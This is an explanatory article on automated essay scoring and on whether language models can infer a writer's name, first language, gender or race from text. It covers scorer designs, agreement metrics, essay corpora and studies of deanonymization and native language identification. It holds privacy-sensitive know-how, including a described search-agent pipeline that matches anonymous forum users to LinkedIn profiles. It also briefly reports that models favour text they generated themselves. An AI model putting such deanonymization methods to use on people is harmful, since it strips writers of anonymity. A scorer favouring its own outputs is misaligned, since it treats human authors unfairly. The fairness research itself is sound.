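# Whether language models can tell who wrote an essay, and how to test automated scoring for demographic leakage

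## Automated essay scoring and the ways a writer's identity can enter a score

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to score written answers, usually by predicting the score that trained human raters would give. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, and it now affects real results. ACT, an American college admissions test, has used a program named CRASE for one of the two scores on some of its essays since October 2022, according to *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026). The Texas Education Agency scored its spring 2024 state tests with a hybrid system, in which human raters take over the answers that the program scores with low confidence. A teacher with no technical training can also paste an essay into a chatbot and ask for a score.

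Word choice, mistakes and anecdotes in an essay can reveal the writer's first language, gender or background. A program that processes the whole text also processes these clues, and whether they change the score depends partly on how the program works.

### How a scorer turns text into a number

The oldest design starts from hand-built features, measurable properties of a text that developers choose in advance, such as its length or its rate of spelling mistakes. CRASE5, the current ACT version, computes 39 of them for each essay. A statistical model then learns from human-scored essays which feature values go with which scores. Wood and colleagues trained the model on 8,862 essays from 16 writing tasks (the questions students answer). They used gradient-boosted regression, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the error left by the earlier ones. The model outputs a decimal,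 such as 3.589, and cut points then convert it to a whole score from 1 to 6. The cut points are set so that each score goes to the same share of training essays as it did when a human rater scored them.

A newer design drops the list of features and trains a language model, a neural network that has already learned the patterns of a language from a great deal of text. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained a model named XLNet in this way, and then searched its internal features for traces of the writers' groups. XLNet converts pieces of words into lists of numbers, passes them through layers that adjust each piece to its context, and condenses the whole essay into one list of features, h₁ to hₙ. The score is a weighted sum of these:

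score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Training adjusts the weights w, the constant b and the layers beneath them until the squared difference between predicted and human scores is small. No one chooses what each h represents, so there is no list to check for one that tracks, for example, growing up speaking Spanish.

A general model such as GPT-4o can also score essays without such training, if it is given an instruction in ordinary words and a rubric that describes what each score requires. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the role of an experienced educator, the rubric, three example essays that humans had scored 6, 3 and 1, and a series of steps to work through. The model wrote its score and an explanation as text. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based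 automated essay scoring*, combined the two approaches by keeping the rubric in the instruction and also training Gemma 3, an openly available model, on 480 scored essays.

### Measuring agreement with human raters

Developers judge a scorer mainly by its agreement with people. The plain percentage of matching scores flatters any scorer when most essays get the same middling score, because two raters who guessed would often match. Kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ the share that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each score, then

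kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa treats a miss by one point like a miss by four. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) instead charges each miss the square of its size, adds up the charges, and compares the total with the total that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (observed charges / chance charges)

Suppose two invented scorers, A and B, each score the same 20 essays from 1 to 3. The cells count essays.

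| Human score | A gives 1 | A gives 2 | A gives 3 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Both scorers match the human on 16 of the 20 essays, so pₒ is .80. Like the human, each gives 5 essays a 1, 10 a 2 and 5 a 3, so pₑ is .375 and kappa is .68 for both. A's four misses are each by one point, so its squared errors sum to 4. B's four are each by two points, so its squared errors sum to 16. The sum expected by chance is 20, so QWK is .80 for A and .20 for B.

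Kappa and QWK also diverge in real data. On one part of the ACT rubric, two human raters reached a kappa of only .55 but a QWK of .83, because nearly all their disagreements were by a single point. CRASE5 reached a QWK of .85 with each of them. The usual minimum QWK for operational use is .70. A QWK of 1 is unattainable because human scores contain noise, and *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives the highest achievable value from the reliability of those scores. QWKs from different scales are not directly comparable. When Wood and colleagues moved from a 6-point to an 11-point scale, kappa between program and human fell to .47 while QWK rose to .91.

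More important for fairness, a high overall QWK is very weak evidence that a scorer is accurate for small groups. When scores have a standard deviation of about one point, as ACT's do, taking a full point off every essay by 3 percent of the writers would lower QWK by only about .015.

### The public essay collections

Much of the research on identity and essay scores draws on four public collections, or corpora.

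| Corpus | Essays | Writers | Recorded about the writer | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE 2.0 | over 25,000 | US students, grades 6–12 | gender, race or ethnicity; for most, also economic disadvantage, disability, English learner status | two trained raters, a third where needed; 1–6 |
| ASAP 2.0 | 24,728 | US secondary students | the same five details, with gaps | human raters; 1–6 |
| TOEFL11 | 12,100 | people taking the TOEFL English test, 2006–2007 | first language; by one account also gender | at least two trained raters; low, medium or high |
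| ELLIPSE | 6,482 | US English learners, grades 8–12 | gender, race or ethnicity, grade, economic status | two raters from a pool of 26; 1–5, overall and on six traits |

Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2022) built the first version of PERSUADE, described in *The persuasive essays for rating, selecting, and understanding argumentative and discourse elements*. They kept only essays of at least 150 words in which three quarters of the words were correctly spelled English, a filter that probably removed many beginners in English. Version 2.0 added scores. According to *Content vs. Form* (2026), raters trained separately for each writing task and used a rubric from the SAT, another admissions test. Kwako and Ormerod report a QWK of .745 between the two human raters.

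ASAP 2.0 updates the Automated Student Assessment Prize data, an older collection that had no demographic details. Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality*, added those details, consistent rubrics and the passages that students had read before writing. ASAP 2.0 is not independent of PERSUADE, so a finding that holds on both corpora may rest partly on the same essays. *RubricWorld* (2026) traces the ASAP 2.0 essays to PERSUADE 2.0, but they cannot all come from there, because PERSUADE has only about 13,000 source-based essays and *An explainable fairness-aware AI framework for exam score verification* counts 24,728 essays in ASAP 2.0.

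TOEFL11, a collection of essays from ETS, the company behind the TOEFL, has 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, 2013). The language groups differ in skill. By Gayed's count, 61.2 percent of the essays by German speakers are in the high band, against 17.1 percent of those by Japanese speakers. ETS raters used a five-point scale, but the public files give only the band, so an essay with 2.5 and one with 3.5 both appear as "medium".

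ELLIPSE has the most openly documented scoring. In *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*, Crossley, Tian and colleagues gave the raters bias training and no information about the writers. Agreement was still modest, with kappas from .52 for vocabulary to .60 overall. The team then removed 2,408 of the original 8,890 essays because their scores were unreliable. Removing them made the remaining scores more trustworthy, but it also excluded the essays that people found hardest to judge consistently, which a scorer in a school would still have to score.

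Crossley and colleagues list gender and first language among the details in TOEFL11. But none of the four corpora records both first language and race, so researchers can't use them to test whether, for instance, a scorer treats Black French speakers differently from White French speakers.

### What "identity" can mean

Identity may mean a specific person, such as a student named Ana Ruiz. It may also mean a demographic group, such as girls, Black students or students from poor families, or a language background. A scorer that can't identify Ana as the author might still detect a pattern in her essay that is typical of Spanish speakers, and deleting her name would not remove that pattern.

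Language background needs particular care because a person's first language does not change, whereas English learner is an official status that a school gives and later withdraws. PERSUADE's makers list only the status, yet Yang and colleagues describe the same corpus as recording first-language background and divide its writers into native and non-native speakers. A student who spoke Vietnamese at home and lost English learner status in grade 5 would count as native under that division.

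### Recoverable, used, and unequal

Three claims about a scorer are easy to confuse. Group information is recoverable if someone can predict the group from the text, or from a model's internal features, better than the base rate (the accuracy of always guessing the most common group). The scorer uses this information if changing it, while the quality of the writing stays the same, changes the score. Scores differ between groups if the group averages differ, for whatever reason.

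In an invented example, a ninth-grader named Ana writes an essay arguing that students should have their phones at lunch. Ana grew up speaking Spanish, and her school lists her as an English learner. She gives two reasons and supports one of them. She also writes "I am agree with this idea", a phrasing carried over from Spanish.

Suppose the scorer counts only reasons and evidence, and gives a 4 to a student's essay that contains the phrase "I am agree." Anyone who knows Spanish could guess the student's first language from that phrase, but correcting it doesn't change the score, so the scorer does not use that information. If English learners support their reasons as often as their classmates do, the two groups' average scores will also match.

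Suppose every student runs a grammar checker that removes every trace of Spanish, and the school sends the scorer a record with the line "English learner: yes". Ana's essay gets a 4, but the same essay gets a 5 when a clerk changes the line to "no". The scorer is using group information that nobody could recover from her essay. The scorer's internal features would contain the label, but only because the school supplied it. The group averages could still match if the line raised the scores of weaker English learners by as much as it lowered those of stronger ones.

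In the final case, the scorer no longer uses the record and goes back to counting reasons, but English learners leave a reason unsupported slightly more often, perhaps because they have had fewer lessons on argument. Anyone who wrote Ana's essay would get the same 4, but English learners score a tenth of a point lower on average. That gap doesn't necessarily make it possible to tell from the scores who is an English learner. If one student in ten is an English learner, the best guess for every essay is still "not an English learner", and accuracy stays at the base rate of 90%.

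So a program that predicts the writer's group from an essay establishes only the first claim. Kwako and Ormerod make the same point about their own result. Testing the second claim requires an experiment that changes the cue and leaves the quality alone. Testing the third requires only averages, but averages mix differences in skill with bias, so researchers often compare writers whose essays received the same human score. The difference in machine scores that remains is the conditional score gap.

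### Four routes into the score

Demographic leakage means that information about a writer's group reaches the scorer, whether or not it changes the score. The most direct route is a name or a school record. Ch'ng and Chua (2026) tested the effect of such information in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*. They trained a small language model on ASAP 2.0 twice, once on the essay and its writing task and once with a line in front giving the student's gender, race or ethnicity, economic status, disability and English learner status. The scorer did worse with the extra line, with QWK falling from .727 to .656. Scoring error also differed significantly in 7 of 19 group comparisons, up from 4. Some of the loss may be an artefact, since they tuned the training settings only for the version without the line. Still, nothing in the study suggests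 that a scorer needs such data, and a school can prevent this kind of leakage by not sending it.

Subject matter is harder to remove. ASAP 2.0 replaces personal details with tags, but a sentence about being the only girl on the wrestling team can still reveal the writer's gender. The question being answered may also be a clue, even when the writer discloses nothing. In the PERSUADE essays that Yang and colleagues used, students labelled non-native wrote 374 of the 1,498 answers on distance learning and only 26 of the 875 on summer projects. A program could therefore get some information about a writer's group from the writing task alone.

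Style and error patterns are a third route. A first language influences how people organise an argument, which words they prefer and which mistakes they make. A missing "the", for example, is evidence about both a writer's grammar and their first language, and a scorer may be right to mark it down on a test of English grammar.

The last way a writer's identity can enter a score is through the human scores used for training. A program that learns to reproduce those scores will tend to reproduce their group patterns, fair or not. On the ACT's "Ideas and Analysis" scale, the first human rater's averages were 3.9 for Asian students, 3.8 for White students and 3.1 for Black students; CRASE5's were 4.0, 3.7 and 3.0. These averages do not show whether the raters were biased or the students' writing differed. Wood and colleagues compared the program's scores with the human ones for each group, and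 every group passed on this scale. But that check treats the human scores as correct, so it cannot detect an error that the raters and the program share. A general model working from a rubric has fewer human scores to imitate, though the example essays in its instructions include some, and its original training text may contain prejudices.

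## Whether a model can name the person who wrote a text

A name is the most specific thing a scorer could infer about a writer. In April 2026, several journalists found that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, could name them from their unpublished writing. Researchers have since run much larger tests on newer models. Success depends heavily on how much of a person's writing is already public, and most students have published nothing.

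### The journalists' tests

Kelsey Piper, who writes for the magazine The Argument, gave Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of her unpublished column about political television and asked who wrote it. The model correctly named Piper, while ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, two other prolific commentators. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper describes how she checked that the model wasn't reading her name from her account. She turned memory off and used incognito mode. She got the same answer through the API, the interface that programmers use, and a friend got it on his own computer. Such checks are necessary because a model may have access to the user's identity. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) made an early run through a coding tool for *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. In that run, the model quoted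 the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the same person had written.

A political column narrows the field of possible authors, so Piper tried other genres. Opus 4.7 named her from a progress report on a pupil's writing, a film review and about 500 words of a draft fantasy novel. The text closest to a student essay was her college application, written 15 years earlier. Claude and ChatGPT both named her from it, although Claude at first resisted identifying a college applicant and needed a longer request. The application essay was about competing in policy debate, and Piper accepts that this subject may have helped the models identify her.

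Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, shortened passages of her writing to find out how few words the model needed to name her. According to her results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?*, it needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she began almost 20 years ago, 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel, and as few as 124 words of the eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed some revealing details. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that Tom Chivers was also named correctly, but he used a passage from his 2019 book, which the model may have seen in training.

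Other people who tested models on their own posts and comments got mixed results. One counted four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came more from subject matter than from style. Another, who had a small following, found that Opus 4.7 usually named him, while its successor, Opus 4.8, often refused to guess and never identified him correctly. Informal tests like these can't easily distinguish a model that is unable to name someone from one that Anthropic has trained to decline.

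Opus 4.7 could not name friends of Piper's who publish little under their real names. When given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed Piper and another member of the channel. So the model can sometimes place a writer in the right social circle without identifying the person. A reader of the article suggested that the model may name Piper because she is known for setting models this puzzle, which would make her a good guess whenever anyone sets it. Her tests can't rule that out, because she didn't count how often the model gave her name for strangers' essays. The reader's explanation doesn't fit McArdle's results well, though.

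### Larger tests on later models

Desai and colleagues gave five models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. The largest set of texts was 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an openly available model, for 5%.

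These reviewers were mostly researchers with papers online. Accuracy changes enormously with how visible the writer is:

| Writers and texts | Share that Fable 5.2 named correctly |
|---|---|
| Reddit comments, user inactive in that forum over the past year | 2% |
| Reddit comments, user with 1–50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit comments, user with over 500 posts there | 69% |
| Stories, author with no profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
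| Stories, author with 1,000–10,000 Goodreads ratings | 50% |
| Stories, author with over 10,000 ratings | 100% |

For Reddit, the correct answer was a username, so a model can recognise a person who is neither famous nor using a real name. The researchers also gave each model only a name and asked it to rate how familiar the name was, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of none of the reviews by ICML reviewers it rated 0, and of 76% of those by reviewers it rated 3. Longer reasoning helped most with people the model rated slightly familiar. For Reddit accounts in that group, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 38% at the highest. For unfamiliar accounts it rose from zero to 8%, so accuracy may not stay near zero even for them as models improve.

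Fable 5.2 also named the author more often when the story was longer. It did so for 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. Many school essays would fall in the shorter group.

Language models are trained largely to predict the next piece of a text. The essay *Truesight* argues that few things help that prediction more than a good idea of who is writing, so a model can learn to recognise an author even if nobody sets out to teach it.

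The model recognises a mixture of style and content. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent research papers and gave Opus 5.5 varying amounts of each. It named an author of 12% of the papers from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. The comparison is rough because in the first two conditions they asked who works on the problem rather than who wrote the paper. Still, subject matter alone was often enough for the model to name an author. Style also contributes. Rewriting one set of private reviews to disguise the style but keep the content cut accuracy from about 41% to 15%.

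Models' explanations are a poor guide to which clues they used to identify a writer. Claude told Piper that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, a claim she doubts. A check of explanations for 2,000 ICML reviews found outside support for 96% of the factual claims that could be assessed, but a true claim about a reviewer may not be what led the model to the name.

### Searching for a person from clues

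An agent, a model that can use tools such as web search, can name a writer whose style it has never learned. It collects facts from the text, such as a city, a former employer or a hobby, and searches for someone who fits them. The blogger jefftk recalls in *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026) that identifying forum users in 2023 took custom code to compare writing styles within a small group. Search agents don't need that code because they work from the content of the text.

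In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. The agent then searched the web for the person behind the summary. It named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for most of the rest. It therefore identified 67% of all the users (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each search cost between $1 and $4.

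The 67% figure probably overstates the risk to people who try hard to stay anonymous, since people who link to their LinkedIn page have not. The same team also tested the agent on redacted interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published, and judged by hand that it had identified nine of the scientists and misidentified two.

To measure the effect of scale, Lermen and colleagues replaced the open web with a fixed pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts and tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts. A model first summarised the biographical details on both sides. A similarity search then picked the 100 closest accounts, one model chose the best match or declined, and a second model checked the choice and gave a confidence score. By accepting only the most confident matches, the team found 45% of the people at 99% precision. An older method based on hand-coded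 attributes found 0.1%. At 90% precision, enlarging the pool from 1,000 candidates to 89,000 lowered recall only from 68% to 55%.

The method needs enough information about a person to work. In a separate test, the team matched Reddit users across film forums using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, the method found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. A single persuasive essay on school phones is likely to contain few facts that a search agent could use.

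### Closed and open lists

A model can name a text's author more easily when it has a list of candidates to choose from. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024), a set of authorship tests, distinguishes closed lists, which always include the true author, from open lists, which may not. The model can choose from a closed list by elimination, so even a weak resemblance to one candidate's writing is enough if everyone else fits worse. With an open list, it also has to decide when to name nobody.

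In one test, models received a research paper and a pile of others, about ten by each author, and had to pick out those by the same person. With two authors in the pile, GPT-4 Turbo's first choice was right 83% of the time, against 47% for a random pick. With five authors, it was right 53% of the time, against 18%. Each figure comes from only ten sampled groups, and the models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better. Researchers tend to keep writing about the same topics, and although the prompt told the models to ignore topic, they may have used it anyway.

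Open lists create a problem that accuracy on a closed list conceals. Let π be the share of writers who really are on the list. Let a be the share of those whom the system names correctly and b the share whom it confuses with someone else. Let c be the share of unlisted writers to whom it gives a name anyway. Lermen and colleagues derive

precision = πa / (πa + πb + (1 − π)c)

Suppose a system names 60% of listed writers correctly and 10% wrongly, and also gives a name for 20% of unlisted writers. If every writer is on the list, precision is .60/.70, or 86%. If only one writer in ten is on it, the same system's precision drops to .06/.25, or 24%, so about three names in four are wrong. Requiring more confidence before giving a name raises precision, but the system then names fewer people. Lermen and colleagues calculated that, with a pool of 10,000 Reddit profiles, their search could keep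 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, but would then find only about 9% of the people who had one.

### What this means for scoring

A model is unlikely to be able to name most students from their essays. A scorer has normally not been trained on a ninth-grader's other writing, and without web access it can't search for any. justismills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that the threat is mainly to well-known writers. That is roughly right for schools, though the Reddit results show that it understates the risk to people who post a lot in one place. A teenager with 500 comments in a programming forum, or an adult who has published widely and then takes a writing test, might be more recognisable than a teacher would expect.

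The more ordinary risk comes from a system that keeps students' earlier essays and lets the scorer consult them. The model then only has to choose among perhaps 30 classmates, with several samples from each. AIDBench is the closest evidence, but it is only loosely comparable. Identifying classmates may be harder because they usually answer the same question, which removes most of the clues from topic, and because their essays are much shorter than research papers. But current models are far stronger than the ones Wen and colleagues tested. Without knowing whether models can identify students this way, a school can guard against it by having each essay scored in a fresh session, with no access to the web or to earlier work.

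None of these studies asked a model to score the texts whose authors it named, so they leave open whether recognising an author changes a score. They also all asked for a name directly, and a model that can name Piper when asked may not use that ability when told to apply a rubric. The closest finding, which Desai and colleagues cite from a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, is that models both identify and favour text they generated themselves. Testing for favouritism towards human authors would require a separate comparison of scores for recognised and unrecognised writers whose essays are equally good.

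## Guessing a writer's first language, gender, race and age from prose

A model that cannot name a student may still be able to tell that the student grew up speaking Spanish. It doesn't need other writing by that student, because Spanish speakers share habits in English and the model's training text includes writing by many of them. When people write in a second language, the best models identify their first language more than 90% of the time. Models do somewhat better than the base rate at guessing gender, but mostly no better than the base rate at guessing race and age unless the writer reveals them.

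### How to test a model's guesses

A sound test uses texts whose writers have supplied their own demographic details, for example in a survey. Researchers who assign labels by reading the texts can label only the writers who revealed something about themselves, which makes the task look easier than it is. Researchers then give the model each text and ask about the writer, allowing "uncertain" as an answer because a model that has to choose often defaults to one label. They should also report how many texts the model answered, since it will look accurate if it answers only the easy cases. Finally, they compare its accuracy with the base rate and calculate its recall for each group, meaning the share of that group's members it labels correctly.

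Recall matters most when one group is much larger than the others. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey. Of these, 787 were White, 86 Black, 52 Hispanic and 75 from three smaller categories. A program that labeled everyone White without using the text would be 79% accurate, but its recall would be 100% for White authors and zero for everyone else. On a panel that was half White, the same program's accuracy would be 50%.

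Claude Sonnet 4.5 did hardly better when the researchers asked it to infer race from single posts, and its accuracy was also 79%. It recognised White authors 96% of the time, Black authors 17%, Hispanic authors 22% and the rest between 0% and 3%. Its answer "Black" still carried some information, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. Claude gave that answer for 17% of Black authors' posts but at most 4% of White authors' posts, since it mislabelled only 4% of the latter. Pagan and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that the model has essentially no ability to tell the smaller groups apart.

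Tests also need to count refusals. In the same test, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the attribute. Their accuracy on the posts they did answer is weak evidence of how accurate they would be on the rest.

### First language

Native language identification is the task of working out a writer's first language from text written in a second one. The usual test set is 1,100 essays from TOEFL11, 100 for each of its 11 languages, so random guessing would be right 9.1% of the time. Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, gave these essays to GPT-4 with no training for the task, and it got 91.7% right. The previous record, 89.0%, had required a separately trained model for each language. GPT-3.5 got 74% right. It first attributed 12% of the essays to native English speakers, and when told to choose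 again, it nearly always chose French. GPT-4 got 86.7% right without a list of languages to choose from. It most often confused Hindi and Telugu, perhaps because speakers of both learn the English used in India.

When asked to explain its guesses, GPT-4 cited the kind of evidence a language teacher might use. It linked "related with reality" to Spanish, in which one preposition can mean both "to" and "with". It linked missing articles to Chinese, which has none, and read "Is important understand" as a word-for-word translation from Italian. Some of its reasons were unsound. In one explanation, it said a writer had misspelled "interest" and "horizon" but quoted both words spelled correctly.

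Small open models did far worse a year later. Ng and Markov (2024), in *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification*, put almost the same question to five of them and got accuracies from 13.6% to 56.8%. Gemma labeled most essays French, and LLaMA-2 labeled most Chinese. All five scored below the 71.1% of a simple classifier that only counts words. Because GPT-4 had scored so much higher, Ng and Markov worried that it had seen the test essays in training. Zhang and Salle had thought this unlikely, because the essays are available to researchers but not, as far as they knew, on the open web. After training on other TOEFL11 essays, Gemma reached 90.3%. So the essays contain enough information for a small model to do about as well as GPT-4, but this doesn't show how GPT-4 got its score.

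Newer work makes memorisation a less likely explanation for results of this kind. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, did not ask the model for a language at all. They put a sentence in front of the essay stating that an English learner with a given first language had written it. They then measured how probable the model found the essay, piece by piece, and repeated this for each candidate language L:

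score(L) = Σ log P(piece t of the essay | L, all earlier pieces)

The prediction is the language with the highest score. If the model assigns a high probability to Italian speakers dropping the "it" from "it is important", for example, an essay that drops it will score higher under "Italian" than under "German".

With this method, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, identified the first language of 96.0% of writers in a nine-language version of the TOEFL11 test, 92.0% in a set of essays from Write & Improve, an online platform for English learners, and 84.1% in a six-language set of transcribed speech. The last two sets were not public when Meta released the model. The researchers had also masked names, places, nationalities and non-English words. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was about twice as accurate with this method as when they asked it directly. This suggests that the open models of 2024 may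 have held more information than their direct answers showed, so a poor answer to a direct question is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

School essays are unlikely to be short enough to protect students from these guesses. Accuracy often rose steeply between 50 and 150 words and more slowly after that, and most school essays are longer than 150 words.

#### Skill, content and phrasing

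A model might identify a first language partly from how good the English is, since the language groups in TOEFL11 differ in skill. The speech transcripts rule this out because they include equal numbers of speakers from each language at each of five levels of English. A program given only the level would be right one time in six, so the model's 84.1% accuracy must come from something else. This kind of result is more worrying for scoring, because the model could identify first language even among groups with the same mix of ability.

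Content is another possible shortcut, since a student who mentions her *Abitur* probably went to school in Germany. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, tested how far a model relies on such clues by adding false ones. They took 440 TOEFL11 essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers. They added a signature to some, such as a Spanish name with the address of a language school in Madrid, and a stereotype to others, such as a remark about drinking espresso at the bar. They instructed the model to ignore both.

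Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.5 on the original essays. Adding false signatures cut the score to 24.6, about what random guessing among four languages would give, and adding false stereotypes cut it to 31.0. The model's explanations left out the added lines and sometimes included made-up grammar rules to support the wrong answer.

This shows that a stated clue can override the language of an essay, but not that the model needed such clues. When the researchers blanked out names, places and organisations in the original essays, the score barely changed, to 96.4. Cultural references that didn't include a name could still have helped the model. To exclude those, the researchers had three model calls list oddities of grammar, vocabulary and idiom, and a fourth guess the writer's first language from the lists without seeing the essay. This method scored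 73.7, and false clues hardly changed the result. The score probably understates what language alone reveals, because a nearly flawless essay produces very short lists.

Correcting a writer's mistakes does not hide their first language either. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to identify the writer's first language in 450 Write & Improve essays, before and after four kinds of editing. The model could choose one of nine languages or "other".

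| Editing | One phrase by a Hindi speaker | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | "searches the way how to learn english" | 88.9% |
| Minimal correction by experts | "searches for the way to learn English" | 85.1% |
| Minimal correction by a program | the same | 84.2% |
| Free correction by GPT-4o mini | "searches for ways to learn English" | 64.9% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | "seeks ways to improve their skills" | 28.7% |

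Correcting every plain error lowered accuracy by only about four points. The remaining clues included word choice, literal translations and habits of argument, such as the Hindi speaker's repeated "As we know". Changing Ana's "I am agree" to "I agree" would probably not hide that her first language is Spanish.

High recall for one group means little unless the model gives that answer much less often for everyone else. GPT-4o still recognised 48% of Spanish speakers from the paraphrased essays, but it tended to answer "Spanish" when uncertain, so some of those answers were correct by chance. Qwen3.6-Plus defaulted to "Chinese" in the same way.

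#### Fluent writers and ordinary classrooms

Almost all these tests use learners of English, in equal numbers from a short list of languages. Fluent writers are harder to identify. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) examined abstracts of published research papers from eight groups, including American and British. After training on other abstracts, Qwen3-14B identified the author's group for 73% of papers up to 2015 and 63% of papers from 2023 to 2025, against a base rate of 12.5%. With only a few examples and no training, it got 14.5% on the recent papers and answered "American English" disproportionately often, even though its instructions warned against this. The labels are less certain than in the learner collections, because Utami and Sasano inferred them from authors' names and workplaces.

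The 96% figure therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary American class, where most students grew up speaking English. A model would first have to separate those students from the others, including bilingual students who have spoken English since early childhood. The learner tests include no native speakers, so they don't measure how often a model would mistake one for a learner.

### Gender, race and other attributes

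The best-known early result on other attributes looks almost as strong as the one on first language. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess eight attributes of the users. Its first guesses were right 85.5% of the time overall, with 97.8% for sex, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income.

Much of this accuracy came from reading stated details rather than from inference. The researchers had rated how hard each label was for a person to work out, from 1 to 5. They then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which removed places, names, ages, dates and words such as "husband". For the attributes the tool was meant to hide, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, which people had often more or less stated, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on labels of medium difficulty.

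The clues that survived anonymisation could be content rather than style. One of the paper's examples is a comment about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", which GPT-4 recognised as typical of Melbourne even though the comment names no place. That inference relies on local knowledge, so it would work just as well if the comment were written in another style.

The labels also made the task easier for GPT-4. Staab and colleagues had no survey answers, so they labelled the profiles themselves by reading them, and counted only the labels they were at least quite certain about. The 97.8% is therefore GPT-4's accuracy for people whose sex a human reader could tell from the profile.

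Accuracy drops when the labels come from the writers and the sample includes people who reveal nothing about themselves. Like the Twitter/X panel, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tests a model under these conditions. It asks Kimi K2.6, an open model, to describe the person in each of about 7,500 chatbot conversations. The table compares both models' results with the base rates.

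| Attribute | Claude, from one post | Base rate | Kimi, from one conversation | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 69% | 54% | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| Race or ethnicity | 79% | 79% | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Age group | at most 26% | 26% | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Education | at most 37% | 37% | 33.0% | 59.7% |
| Marital status | at most 60% | 60% | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| English proficiency | not tested | – | 70.4% | 58.9% |

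The models clearly beat the base rate only on gender and English proficiency. Claude also did slightly better than the base rate on political ideology, at 35% against 31%. Kimi did worse elsewhere because it gave common answers, such as "male", "18–34" and "native speaker", even more often than they were true. The best result was on English proficiency, which fits the results on first language.

Despite these low scores, an essay may still reveal its writer's race or age. The Twitter/X posts averaged 92 characters, about a twentieth of the length of a TOEFL11 essay. Both tests also asked the model directly, the method that made Llama 3.1 8B look half as capable as it was. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal features, on two smaller models and found that they could predict most attributes slightly better than the base rate. Later sections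 describe separate tests on school essays, with GPT-4o and with classifiers trained on PERSUADE.

### Topic as a proxy for group

A model can treat groups differently without guessing anyone's group, because a preference for certain topics can favour the groups that write about them more. In the main experiment by Pagan and colleagues, three models repeatedly picked 10 posts out of 100 to recommend. All three favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by authors over 65. When the models saw only the text, the share of posts by authors over 65 was 3.5 percentage points higher among recommended posts than among rejected ones, while the share by authors aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower.

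When the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and other measured features, the typical link between group and recommendation shrank by about a third, and most of the links remained. What remained came from something else in the text, either features they had not measured or an unreported inference about who was writing. Stating each author's demographic details in the instruction changed little, at least when the models were also given likes and follower counts.

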